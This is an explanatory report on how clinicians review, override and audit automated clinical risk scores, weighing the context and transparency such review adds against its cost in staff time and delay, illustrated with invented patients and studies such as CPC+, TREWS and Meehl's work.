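# Human review of automated clinical risk scores: what it adds in context and transparency, and what it costs in time and capacity

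## What is human review of a clinical risk score?

Human review of a clinical risk score is a step in which a nurse, doctor or other member of staff examines the score and may change, stop or confirm it. Hospitals and clinics use these scores to decide which patients to attend to first. A score is a number or a tier (low, medium, high) that software computes from recorded data to estimate how likely a patient is to suffer a stated outcome in a stated period. The outcome differs from tool to tool. The NHS Health Economics Unit's *Risk stratification* (2024) mentions QRisk2 for cardiovascular care, qSOFA for sepsis and PARR-30 for hospital readmission as tools that healthcare providers may already know.

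### From the record to an action

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 78 and has heart failure and diabetes. Her family practice runs a model that estimates each patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay in the next twelve months. The software reads her age, diagnosis codes, prescriptions and the bills for her past care from her file. The model uses four facts from these records. It starts every patient at −3.2, then adds 0.5 for being over 75, 0.8 for heart failure, 0.3 for diabetes and 0.6 for a hospital stay in the past year, which gives Mrs Hale a total of −1.0. The model is a logistic regression, a very common type, so the total t is the logarithm of the odds. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns it into a probability, which is 27% for Mrs Hale.

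Developers get the weights by fitting the model to the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known, so the meaning of the weights depends on which outcome the developers chose. *Risk Stratification Methods, Use Cases, and Lessons Learned* (Switaj, 2025) describes a score from the US Military Health System whose weights come from a regression on cost and claims data. Each diagnosis has a weight, and the weights are added together. A healthy patient might score 0 or 0.5, while someone with several chronic conditions might score 6 or more. The score represents the resources a patient is likely to need, which is related to the danger the patient is in but not the same. A reviewer who confuses the two will change scores that were already right.

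A risk score affects a patient's care only when someone attaches an action to it. Mrs Hale's practice puts patients who score 30% or higher in a high-risk group, and a care manager telephones each of them. A care manager, usually a nurse or social worker, keeps in touch with patients between visits and arranges services for them. Mrs Hale scored 27%, so she does not get a call. The practice chose the 30% threshold largely because about a hundred patients score that high, and its one care manager can follow about a hundred patients.

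Suppose a nurse who has known Mrs Hale for years reviews the list before it takes effect. The nurse knows that Mr Hale, who used to sort his wife's pills, died in March, and that Mrs Hale has stopped driving. In this report, *context* means facts like these, which are relevant to a patient's risk but missing from the model's inputs. The nurse moves Mrs Hale into the high-risk group and notes why, and the care manager rings her that week.

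The nurse's check is a *review step* of the type called adjudication, because she can raise, lower or keep the computed score. In some other designs, the reviewer decides only whether an alert reaches the treating team. A rating that clinical staff assign from their own knowledge of the patient, such as the "worry score" Switaj mentions, is not a review step because there is no computed score to review.

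### Measuring whether a score was right

A year later, the practice can compare its high-risk group with the patients who had an unplanned hospital stay. Suppose it has 1,000 patients and 80 of them had one. These figures are invented and describe the computed score before any nurse reviewed it.

| | Hospital stay within a year | No hospital stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | 40 | 60 | 100 |
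| Below the threshold | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients who suffer the outcome whom the system had marked as high risk, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of patients marked as high risk who go on to suffer the outcome, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Both depend on the threshold. If the practice lowered it to 20%, it would find more of the 80, but the care manager would probably make a larger share of her calls to patients who would not have needed a hospital bed.

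The third measure, the *AUC* (area under the curve), doesn't depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a hospital stay had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks patients no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks them perfectly has an AUC of 1. The practice has 80 × 920 = 73,600 possible pairs of one patient from each group. If it had kept only the two tiers, not the percentages, the AUC would be about 0.72.

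Suppose the nurse moves 20 patients up into the high-risk group and 5 of them later go into hospital. Sensitivity rises to 45 out of 80, or 56%, but moving patients up can never lower sensitivity, even if the nurse picks them at random. PPV falls to 45 out of 120, just under 38%, and the care manager has 20 more people than she can follow. With a fixed number of places, a reviewer helps only by replacing patients with others who are more likely to go into hospital. If the nurse also moves 20 patients down, and only 2 of them go into hospital, the group is back to 100 and contains 43 of the 80, so both measures are higher than before the review.

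The score is meant to change outcomes, which complicates reading the table. If the care manager's calls keep a patient out of hospital, that patient appears in the table as a false alarm.

### The two-step rule in CPC+

The clearest real example comes from Comprehensive Primary Care Plus (CPC+), a payment programme of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs Medicare insurance. The programme launched in 14 regions in 2017, added four more in 2018 and ran until December 2021. CMS's *Findings at a Glance* reports that 3,070 practices with more than 17 million patients took part at the start. Practices received a monthly care management fee for each Medicare patient on top of their other payments, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Primary Care Plus*. Each practice joined one of two tracks, and Track 2 required more of practices and paid them more.

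One of those duties was to sort every patient by risk in two steps. In its *2017 CPC+ Implementation Guide* (2017), CMS told Track 2 practices to start with diagnoses, insurance claims or another algorithm, and explicitly not with the care team's intuition. The team then considered its own perception of the patient's risk and adjusted the result if needed. By the end of 2017, Track 2 practices also had to have software that let staff update a score. Track 1 practices needed only an algorithm in their first year. CMS's *CPC+ Care Delivery Requirements Crosswalk* (2019) shows that they had to add the second step in their second year, and that in 2019 CMS replaced the two-step rule for both tracks with a general requirement to risk-stratify all patients.

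The first step uses an algorithm because it can sort all of a practice's patients, including those who turn up only in a crisis, and no doctor can keep several thousand people in mind. But CMS's *2018 CPC+ Implementation Guide* (2018) describes the result as a rough segmentation and a starting place for the second step, which CMS called "clinical intuition". CMS defined this as adjusting the score to account for information that the algorithm's data sources lack, such as social needs, health literacy, family support, and medical or behavioural needs that the first step left out.

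CMS also wrote that algorithms alone can miss "up to 20 percent" of the patients who might benefit from care management. It took the figure from Hayes and McCarthy's *Care Management Plus*, a case study published in December 2016 by the Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation. In the case study, Teresa Garrett, a nurse and former executive at Intermountain Healthcare, a health system in Utah and Idaho, said that algorithms fail to identify "at least 20 percent" and suggested that psychosocial problems might be the reason. Her estimate implies that the algorithms' sensitivity, the share of such patients they find, is at most 80%, whereas CMS's wording implies that it is at least 80%. Garrett may well have been right, but the case study gives no count to support her figure.

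CMS cited Hong, Siegel and Ferris (2014), *Caring for High-Need, High-Cost Patients*, for its claim that a blend of algorithm and judgement works best. They compared how 18 care management programmes worked and concluded that a hybrid of software and human selection may be the most reliable way to choose patients, though more complex to implement. They had picked all 18 as successful programmes. Without failed programmes for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the success came from how the programmes chose patients.

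### The questions a reviewer answers

Hayes and McCarthy describe human review at a large internal medicine clinic in Salt Lake City that belongs to Intermountain and serves about 6,500 adults. Four times a year, the health system sends the clinic's care manager, the nurse Nancy Swanson, a list of patients who are in its top 1% for use and cost of care, or at risk of joining them. The algorithm uses recent use of services, costs, chronic diagnoses and predicted risk of adverse events. Swanson contacts the patients on the list, many of whom have recently had major surgery. Some are delighted to hear from her, and others say they have everything under control. The clinic's doctors can also refer patients to her directly, whether or not the algorithm listed them. These patients often have uncontrolled diabetes or severe depression and, in her experience, may not be very ill yet but will be without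 help.

Swanson's two groups correspond to two questions that CMS suggested practices ask of their own lists. Does the list leave out patients who would benefit from care management? And does it rank as high risk some who should have scored lower? For an individual patient, the CMS guides turn these into things that staff can check:

- Does she live alone, and can she still drive?
- Does she have a behavioural health condition, a cognitive impairment or a disability that the first step did not account for?
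- Does she understand her treatment, and is there a relative or other caregiver who helps?
- Would she accept a care manager, or do her family or a specialist's team already do that job?

Some practices standardised part of the review with cognitive tests, assessments of daily functioning or the Patient Activation Measure. Others relied on what the doctor and team already knew about the patient.

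A patient whose daughter already manages her care well may be at high risk and still have little use for a care manager. CMS wanted practices to find people who were both at high risk and likely to benefit, but a reviewer with only one score to edit has to combine both judgements in it. Hong and colleagues noted that doctors tend to refer patients who are hard to manage, who are not necessarily those at high risk of future hospital use or cost. If a doctor raises such a patient's score and an analyst later checks it against hospital stays, the change will look like a mistake, although the doctor may have been answering a different but sensible question.

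The order in which a team reviews patients also matters. CMS suggested that teams might begin with the two highest risk levels. This limits the work, and it would have caught Mrs Hale, who was just under the cutoff. It is also a good way to find people who scored too high. But someone who has almost no records because he never sees a doctor will be in the lowest tier, and a team that starts at the top may never review him.

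### The trade-off

Review may add information that the model lacks, catch errors, and allow a named person to explain the patient's risk level, but it uses staff time and may delay action. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* describes a similar tradeoff, in which clinicians' referrals and health-risk assessments can supply more detailed and actionable data but take time and resources. These are empirical claims, and any of them can be false in a particular clinic.

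Review adds information only when the reviewer knows something true and relevant to the outcome that is missing from the inputs, and gives it roughly the right weight. Mrs Hale's nurse knew two such things. A colleague who lowers a score because the patient seemed cheerful is also using information from outside the data, but may have made the estimate worse. Reviewers can also catch errors in the data, but only if they look at what went into the score. They might notice, for example, that a diagnosis of heart failure came from a test that a doctor ordered to rule it out. They can also introduce errors of their own.

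Recording who changed a score and why contributes to *transparency*, the extent to which an outsider can establish why a patient received a risk level, who changed it and for what reason. An entry such as "27%, raised to high by the practice nurse on 4 May, husband who managed her medicines has died" allows Mrs Hale, her daughter or an auditor to question the decision, which an entry of "high" alone would not. The functions that CMS listed for Track 2 risk-scoring software in 2017 included updating a score and sorting patients by it, but no field for the reason for a change. Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues, in *Predictive Performance and Algorithmic Equity*, extracted both the computed score and every clinician's alteration from the records of Penn Medicine, an academic health system in Philadelphia. The computed score was Epic's General Risk Score, which runs from 0 to 15 and is proprietary,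 so an outsider could establish that a clinician had changed a score but could not work out how the original had been calculated.

*Throughput* is the number of patients or alerts that a clinic or hospital fully processes per unit of time. At three minutes a patient (an invented figure), a nurse needs 50 hours to review all 1,000 patients in the table. CMS advised a formal pass through the whole list at least once a year. The review displaces whatever else she would have done in those hours. If she is also the care manager, she has less time for the telephone calls that the score was supposed to direct.

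*Delay* is the time from the computation of a score to the action it prompts, including any wait for a reviewer. A score that predicts risk over the next year can wait three days for review without much harm. On a hospital ward, where a score may indicate that a patient will deteriorate within hours, a three-day wait would make the warning useless, and even a short wait could use up much of the time staff have to respond. Some designs let the treating team act during the review, so that it still takes staff time but does not delay action.

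To test any of these claims, a researcher has to compare the score plus review with the score alone. A practice that adopts a score, a reviewer and a new care manager in the same month, as a CPC+ practice might have done, can learn whether the package helped its patients, but not how much the reviewer contributed.

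## Where can the review step be placed?

The placement of the review step determines which scores a reviewer sees, and therefore which errors she can catch. A clinic might ask her to adjudicate every score, screen alerts before the treating team receives them, or review only the cases that meet a stated rule. It might instead leave the check to the treating clinician, or audit a sample after staff have acted. It can also combine these designs.

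Mr Doyle, another invented patient, belongs to the same practice as Mrs Hale. He is 71 and has diabetes, and he injected insulin every day until his wife died two months ago. He still collects the insulin, so his record shows no gap in prescriptions. Nobody has recorded the death or the missed injections. The model estimates his chance of an unplanned hospital stay in the next year at 28%, just under the practice's threshold of 30%. If stopping insulin triples the odds, his rise from 0.39 to 1.17, a probability of 54%, and he should have been near the top of the care manager's list.

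### Adjudicating every score

Under this design, the practice nurse reviews all 1,000 patients. For each one, she uses the computed score, the chart and anything she remembers about the patient. She may raise, lower or keep the score within a fixed limit, say ten percentage points. The software should store both scores, her name, the date and her reason. The care manager waits for the finished list, unless the practice allows the care manager to start from the computed scores. If the nurse does not review a patient, the computed score stands.

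Suppose the nurse has heard about the funeral. She rings Mr Doyle, he admits he has stopped injecting insulin, and she raises his risk score from 28% to 38%, which puts him in the high-risk group. A nurse who had never met him would see the 28% and regular insulin prescriptions, and would probably agree with the model.

The review can also come too late to be useful. If the practice reviews its list each January and Mrs Doyle dies in March, her husband may wait ten months for a nurse to look at his score again.

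### Screening alerts before the treating team gets them

In alert screening, someone who is not treating the patient examines each alert and decides whether to pass it on. Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California do this from a remote centre. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, describes the process in *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023). When a patient's score crosses the threshold, a nurse at the centre opens the chart. If the chart supports the alert, she contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and document both. The remote nurse later checks the chart to confirm that the evaluation took place. Kaiser also took the scores off frontline clinicians' dashboards (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, 2020), so the ward depends on the remote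 nurse to pass alerts on.

At Houston Methodist, a Texas health system, two people in succession screen alerts from a patch that measures patients' heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* that a technician looks at each alert first and dismisses about half. The rest go to a nurse in a virtual intensive care unit, who contacts the bedside nurse or calls out the emergency team. The ward has to wait for both reviewers, and if neither responds, it may not hear of the alert at all, so this design needs a time limit after which the alert goes to the ward anyway.

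Alert screening can't help Mr Doyle, because he scored below 30%. If his practice adopted it, the nurse would check the 100 patients who scored 30% or more and decide which of them the care manager should ring. Nobody would ask her about Mr Doyle, even if she lived next door to him and had seen the unopened insulin in his fridge.

A reviewer who sees only alerts can remove false alarms but cannot find the patients the score missed, because those patients are below the threshold. In the practice's figures, 40 of the 100 patients above the threshold went into hospital, and so did 40 of the 900 below it. Suppose the nurse stops 30 alerts and is wrong about 2 of them. The care manager now has 70 patients, of whom 38 will go into hospital, so PPV rises from 40% to 54% and sensitivity falls from 50% to just under 48%. If the nurse stopped all 60 false alarms and no correct alerts, PPV would rise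 to 100%, but sensitivity would still be 50%.

A practice could avoid this problem by lowering the threshold to 20% and relying on the nurse to stop the extra false alarms. Mr Doyle would then trigger an alert, but because of the lower threshold rather than the nurse's review. There would also be many more charts to read, and a screener who has only the chart may well stop Mr Doyle's alert because the prescriptions look regular.

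Screening may also make the gap worse over time, because staff notice the alerts they dismiss but not the patients who never triggered one. Nguyen and colleagues report that Houston Methodist changed its alert rules in three ways after launch: it raised the upper limit for heart rate, lowered the lower limit for breathing rate, and stopped issuing alerts for skin temperature alone. All three changes reduce the number of alerts. They may have been sensible, but a hospital that learns only from its false alarms will tend to move its thresholds toward fewer alerts.

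### Asking the treating clinician to confirm or dismiss

Some hospitals send the alert straight to the doctor treating the patient. TREWS, a machine-learning system for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs), works this way. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used it. The alert page lists the measurements that went into the model and stars those that counted most. The doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives, and the system records the choice.

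Unlike a remote screener, the treating clinician can look at the patient. An emergency doctor told the interviewers that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." If Mr Doyle had scored 31%, his family doctor could have asked him how he was getting on with the injections. At 28% there is no alert to confirm, so this design, like alert screening, misses patients who score below the alert threshold. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, so even careful review of its alerts could not identify the other 18% of patients with sepsis.

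If the doctor who receives the alert also reviews it, there is no wait for a separate reviewer, but the alert may wait until the doctor has time. Across five hospitals and 31,591 alerts, clinicians entered an evaluation within one hour for 53% and within three hours for 73%. They never entered one for 11%, or about 3,500 alerts. Some of those patients may still have been treated promptly, since a doctor can act on an alert without filling in the form. Alerts can also be delayed before they reach the doctor. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues did their interviews, the developers had followed clinicians' advice to hold each alert until the patient had a sign of organ dysfunction, so that doctors would have something to verify. This delay makes the alert easier to judge but reduces the warning time.

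### Sending only some cases to a reviewer

Selective review needs a rule for choosing the cases. Mr Doyle's practice might send the nurse only the scores between 25% and 35%, because a modest correction there could change whether the patient gets a call. If 80 patients fall in that range, she reviews those 80, and everyone else gets the computed result without waiting. She sees the same information as she would if she adjudicated every score, and may move a patient across the threshold in either direction. The software should record which rule sent her each case.

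Mr Doyle is in the range. The nurse may know only what is in his chart, but with 80 patients instead of 1,000 she has time to find out more. Calling each of the 80 for ten minutes takes about 13 hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole practice. The rule does not help a man in the same position whose computed score is 15%.

English telephone services choose which cases to review by the outcome the software recommends. Call handlers without clinical training use NHS Pathways, linked algorithms that use a caller's answers to assign a level of care and a time frame. This result is a tier rather than a probability, but it determines what happens next in much the same way. Mastercall's *Service on a Page* (2022) describes a scheme in which a clinician rings back callers assigned a less urgent ambulance, a trip to an emergency department or an urgent same-day appointment, along with some of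 those assigned same-day primary care. The scheme does not list callers assigned self-care, so a caller wrongly given that outcome would probably miss this check.

A selective design needs a rule for cases that are chosen for review but left waiting in a queue. NHS England set one in 2023 for some of the less urgent 999 calls about overdoses and threats of suicide, in guidance reproduced in South East Coast Ambulance Service's *FOI 250126a 999 overdose and suicidal ideation calls November 2023* (2025). The dispatch software must flag these calls for urgent clinical review and give a warning if no review has happened within 30 minutes. A further step follows automatically at 40 minutes if no clinician has reached the patient. In Mr Doyle's practice, an unreviewed case could keep its computed score, but he would then get no call, so the practice might prefer to treat unreviewed patients in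 the range as high risk.

### Auditing a sample after the action

An auditor reviews cases that staff have already dealt with. She can see the score, the action and often the outcome, and she records whether the decision was sound. Her review doesn't delay care, but it can't change what happened in those cases. Audits are easy to postpone because skipping one doesn't change any patient's care that day.

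Badger's *Quarterly Clinical Audit* (2022), from a British out-of-hours service, describes a typical procedure, although it covers clinicians' consultations and not risk scores. Senior clinicians draw a random sample for each colleague, read the case records and award 0, 1 or 2 marks on each criterion. What such an audit can find depends on its criteria. South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Telephone Triage Audit Practice Development* (2024) measures staff who use triage software against the software's licence, the training guidance and the service's own procedures. This can reveal that a call handler used the software badly, but is much less likely to reveal that the software was wrong, because someone who faithfully follows a mistaken algorithm can still get full marks.

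If the practice audits 50 of its 1,000 patients at random, Mr Doyle has a 5% chance of being selected, and if it samples only the high-risk group, he has no chance. It could instead review the charts of everyone who scored below 30% and then had an unplanned hospital stay. He may well be one of them by then, and the audit would come too late for him. But if several of the charts mention a recent bereavement, the practice could start asking patients about it.

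### What the reviewer may change

Under any design, a clinic has to decide how far a reviewer can move a score. A limit protects patients from a careless reviewer but also restricts a well-informed one. With the ten-point limit, the nurse can raise Mr Doyle's score only to 38%, although his true risk is 54%. He still gets a call, because 38% is high enough. But if the man at 15% has also stopped his insulin, his true risk is about 35%, and the nurse can raise his score only to 25%, which is too low for a call.

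The limit on raising a score can differ from the limit on lowering it. In a Danish hospital score that runs from 0 to 20, nurses may subtract up to 4 points or add up to 6, under criteria that each ward's managers set. For *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022) watched one nurse take 2 points off a chronically ill patient's score, so the nurse didn't have to call the doctor as the protocol would otherwise have required. Another nurse refused to adjust scores because a lower score can postpone the next check, and he would feel responsible if the patient got worse in the meantime.

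A clinic worried that reviewers will wrongly lower scores could allow them only to raise scores. No patient would then lose a call because a nurse was too optimistic. But review could only enlarge the high-risk group, and the care manager can still follow only about a hundred people. She would have to leave some of the group out, which has the same effect as lowering their scores, and there would be no record of it unless she wrote down whom she left out and why.

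### Reasons, first impressions and waiting

Requiring a reason for each change takes some time, but the reason can be more useful than the change itself. A care manager can act on "Stopped insulin after wife's death" but not on "clinical judgement". If the software requires a reason only when the nurse disagrees with the score, agreeing is quicker, and a nurse with 400 charts left may agree just to save time. The practice could ask for a brief reason either way, though this would slow the review.

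The practice could also have the nurse write down her own estimate before the software displays the score. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, observes that when software takes over a task, the person's role shifts to monitoring and evaluating its output. Estimating first keeps the nurse doing the original task, and should reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. This takes longer, and it works less well in designs where the nurse can infer the score from being sent the case. An alert screener already knows that the score is high, because only high scores trigger alerts, and a nurse who receives only scores between 25% and 35% can guess the figure before she opens the chart.

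Finally, the action can wait for the review or go ahead during it. English ambulance services have tried both with category 2 calls, the second most urgent kind. Patient Safety Learning, citing the trade journal HSJ, reports that West Midlands held back ambulances for some of these calls by up to 23 minutes so that a clinician could check them first. Three other services had clinicians check about 40% of the calls but sent an ambulance as soon as one was free. Holding the ambulance gives the clinician time to cancel an unnecessary journey, but a patient who needs it waits longer.

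The table shows staff time per patient, averaged over all 1,000 patients in the invented practice and assuming each review takes three minutes. Depending on where the review step is placed, the nurse or doctor reviews 1,000 scores, 100 alerts, 80 selected cases or 50 audited ones.

| Design | Errors it can catch | Delay | Staff time per patient scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudication of every score | False alarms and missed patients, if the reviewer has or finds the missing fact | Days or weeks for a full list, unless staff act on computed scores meanwhile | 3 minutes |
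| Alert screening | False alarms only | The time to review the chart, before the treating team hears of the alert | 18 seconds |
| Confirmation by the treating clinician | False alarms only | No separate reviewer, but the alert waits until the clinician reads it | 18 seconds, from the treating clinician |
| Selective review | False alarms and missed patients, among the selected cases | Only for the selected cases, and none if action goes ahead during review | 14 seconds, or 62 with a ten-minute call to each selected patient as well |
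| Audit after action | False alarms and missed patients in the sample, usually too late for those patients | None | 9 seconds |

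## What do clinicians know that the model does not?

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, gives the classic example of a fact that a person knows and a formula lacks. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula's prediction.

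A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, but it is too rare for the formula to include. Hardly anyone in the developer's data will have had one on the night in question, so the developer cannot estimate its weight well. Mr Doyle's unopened insulin is a similar fact, though less decisive. The nurse can check by telephone whether the insulin is unopened, and that fact raises his risk from 28% to 54%.

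A rare fact can matter a great deal to one patient, as it does to Mr Doyle, but have little effect on the model's average performance. Suppose 3 of the practice's 1,000 patients have stopped a vital medicine without anyone recording it, and all 3 will go into hospital. A nurse who finds all of them raises sensitivity by at most 3 out of the 80 patients who will be admitted, or about 4 percentage points. Leaving the fact out of the model was not a modelling mistake.

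### Too many broken legs

In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who can freely overrule formulas find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones.

Suppose 5 of the 1,000 patients are real exceptions and the nurse recognises all of them, but she also mistakes one in twenty of the others, about 50 people, for exceptions. She then makes 55 changes, of which 5 are right. Even an observant nurse with a good memory could do more harm than good, because real exceptions are much rarer than patients who look like exceptions.

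Formulas have matched or beaten clinicians in most studies comparing the two. Meehl had found 16 to 20 such studies by 1954, according to the passage quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in their head, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule weighs it. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the patient, which counts against the idea that meeting the patient is the reviewer's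 great advantage.

But these studies mostly compared a clinician's predictions with a formula's, whereas a reviewer starts from the formula's result and may leave it unchanged. A clinician can also predict less accurately than a formula while noticing things it lacks, if she gives them the wrong weight. In one early comparison, an equation was clearly better than psychiatric staff at predicting how patients would do after shock therapy. The equation's inputs were rather vague impressions of the kind the staff formed every day, so the impressions were useful, but the staff seem to have combined them badly. Likewise, a therapist who senses that a client may be suicidal can rate that impression on a scale and let a formula weigh it along with everything else.

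### What clinicians say they consider

Interviews at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), an academic medical centre in Portland, give some idea of what primary care clinicians think a model misses. OHSU's clinics took part in CPC+, and in 2018 they began using a model from the health records company Epic that estimates a patient's chance of an emergency department visit or hospital admission in the next year. Its inputs are Medicare and Medicaid status, relationship status, whether the patient has a primary care clinician, hospital and emergency visits in the past year, and twelve high-risk diagnoses. The software converts this estimate into a tier from 0 to 4, which the clinician can raise or lower by one.

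A researcher interviewed nine clinicians (seven physicians, a nurse practitioner and a physician's assistant) who were responsible for 3,029 adjudicated scores, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The research team sorted their answers into five themes: the severity of the disease, the patient's mental health, social support, the patient's ability to manage their own care, and whether a care manager could do anything useful. The clinicians considered patients lower-risk if they understood their illness, took their medicines and kept to a plan.

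The research team concluded that data in the record could represent only two of the five themes, disease severity and behavioural health. Researchers elsewhere found something similar when 35 nurses and social workers chose patients for intensive care management. The staff considered factors such as patients' motivation and whether their health was improving or worsening, and models built from record data alone could not adequately reproduce their choices.

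The interviews covered only nine people at two practices, and people are not always right about what drives their own decisions. So it helps that the OHSU team also checked which patients clinicians had moved to a higher risk tier. Consistent with the interviews, these patients tended to take more medicines and to have a positive depression screen, poorly controlled blood sugar or a high level of a blood marker for heart failure. The adjusted tiers also predicted outcomes better than the computed ones, so at least some of the clinicians' knowledge was real.

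Clinicians were also more likely to raise the scores of men, older patients and Black patients, even after the analysis accounted for the other factors. The team could not tell whether racial bias played a part. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether her belief about a patient comes from knowing the patient for years or from a stereotype.

### Raising a score to get someone help

Some of the nine clinicians said they occasionally raised a score to get a patient more resources, regardless of the risk they saw. If a patient would clearly benefit from a care manager and needs a high tier to get one, a doctor may care more about helping the patient than about the tier's definition.

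But the score then stops being an estimate of risk. At OHSU, tier 2 means a 10% to 19% chance of an emergency visit or admission, and tier 3 means 20% to 59%. Suppose a doctor moves a patient with a 12% risk into tier 3 because she lives alone and mixes up her pills. A colleague who sees the 3 will assume her risk is at least 20%. The colleague cannot tell whether the doctor knew of a danger the model had not accounted for, or accepted the 12% estimate and wanted the patient to have help.

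If many doctors move lower-risk patients into tier 3 to get them a care manager, the tier's average risk falls. Adding 25 patients with a risk of 12% to 100 with an average risk of 35% lowers the average to about 30%. If the next model were trained on the adjusted tiers, it would predict a mixture of who gets ill and whom doctors want to help. A clinic could avoid most of this by adding a separate box for "would benefit from a care manager", so that doctors don't have to misstate a patient's risk to request one.

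### Where the missing fact is

A model can lack a fact for three reasons, which call for different remedies: nobody recorded it, someone recorded it only in free text, or the developer did not use it even though it was in the data.

Records usually don't show how a patient looks today. For *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* (2021), Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues held focus groups with 45 nurses at six Danish hospitals that use scores built from vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level. The nurses said they also relied on what they called the "clinical gaze", which included feeling the patient's forehead, listening to the breathing, and noticing whether someone was pale, blue or sweaty. Some also mentioned a gut feeling that something was about to happen. One nurse described ringing a doctor about a patient who worried her,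 and said it sounded much less serious when the score was only 2.

The nurses thought that this skill took years to develop, and that it was hard to adjust a score without knowing the patient. So a review step adds unrecorded context only if the reviewer has the skill and knows the patient. When Langkjaer and colleagues watched nurses at work, one said that the electronic record "does not really say anything" until she had seen the patient. Yet busy nurses sometimes left the measurements to students or healthcare assistants. A nurse who then adjusts the score from the office has missed the best chance to learn what the measurements don't show.

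Free-text notes contain facts that a model built on codes and numbers cannot use. A note might mention that a patient's husband has died, or that she has had a cough for three weeks. A reviewer can find these facts without knowing the patient, but needs time to read the notes. Software that reads notes may take over some of this work.

The OHSU model leaves out useful context that is already recorded. Its inputs include whether a patient has certain diagnoses, but not blood sugar results, which show how bad a patient's diabetes is. A doctor is right to raise the score because of a terrible result, but she has to do this by hand for each patient, while a developer could do it for everyone by adding a variable.

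The same fact may be recorded for some patients and not for others. Blood thinners, for example, make severe bleeding more likely. A patient who has gone to the same hospital for years probably has them on a medication list, so a better model might be enough to account for them. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have no record of them anywhere, so someone has to ask the patient.

### Testing whether doctors add information

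Interviews can show what clinicians believe they know. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test of whether clinicians' decisions contain useful information that the model's inputs lack. They tried it on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract.

Doctors often assess patients with gastrointestinal bleeding using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23. It uses nine facts: sex, pulse, blood pressure, two blood tests, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or has fainted during this illness. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Alur and colleagues treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure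 to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be admitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

The first comparison was between the doctors and simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score. A decision counted as correct if the patient was admitted and had a bad outcome, or was sent home and did not have one.

| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity |
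|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors do poorly on correct decisions, but this measure counts an unnecessary night in hospital as equal to a missed haemorrhage. Doctors obviously consider the missed haemorrhage worse. They admitted nearly everyone and missed very few people, much as the rule of admitting anyone scoring above 0 would have done. A hospital manager looking only at this table might reasonably decide that the doctors add nothing to the score.

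The test asks something else. Once we know a patient's nine inputs, does the doctor's decision tell us anything more about the outcome? It works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose nine inputs are identical, so that any model using only those inputs must give both the same score.
2. Count the doctors' wrong decisions across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions and leave their outcomes as they were. Then count the wrong decisions again.
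4. Repeat the third step many times (Alur and colleagues did it 1,000 times), and see how often the shuffled decisions are as good as the real ones.

Suppose a doctor saw two patients with identical values for the model's nine inputs, admitted one who turned out to need an emergency procedure, and sent home the other, who was fine. Swapping those decisions would make both wrong. If the doctor had used only the nine inputs and chance, a swap would have been just as likely to help as to hurt. So if doctors' real decisions match the outcomes better than nearly all versions in which decisions are randomly swapped between patients with identical inputs, the doctors must have been using something else that was related to the outcome.

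Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs, better in 2 and no different in the other 956. If swapping were equally likely to help or hurt, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a billion tries. The doctors knew something that was not in the nine inputs, even though the score alone could match or beat them on accuracy.

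The evidence that this information exists is very strong, but it comes from only 44 pairs out of 1,000. Since the doctors admitted 86% of patients, in most pairs both patients must have been admitted, and swapping two identical decisions changes nothing. We therefore learn little from the test about whether doctors could have distinguished between the many patients they admitted.

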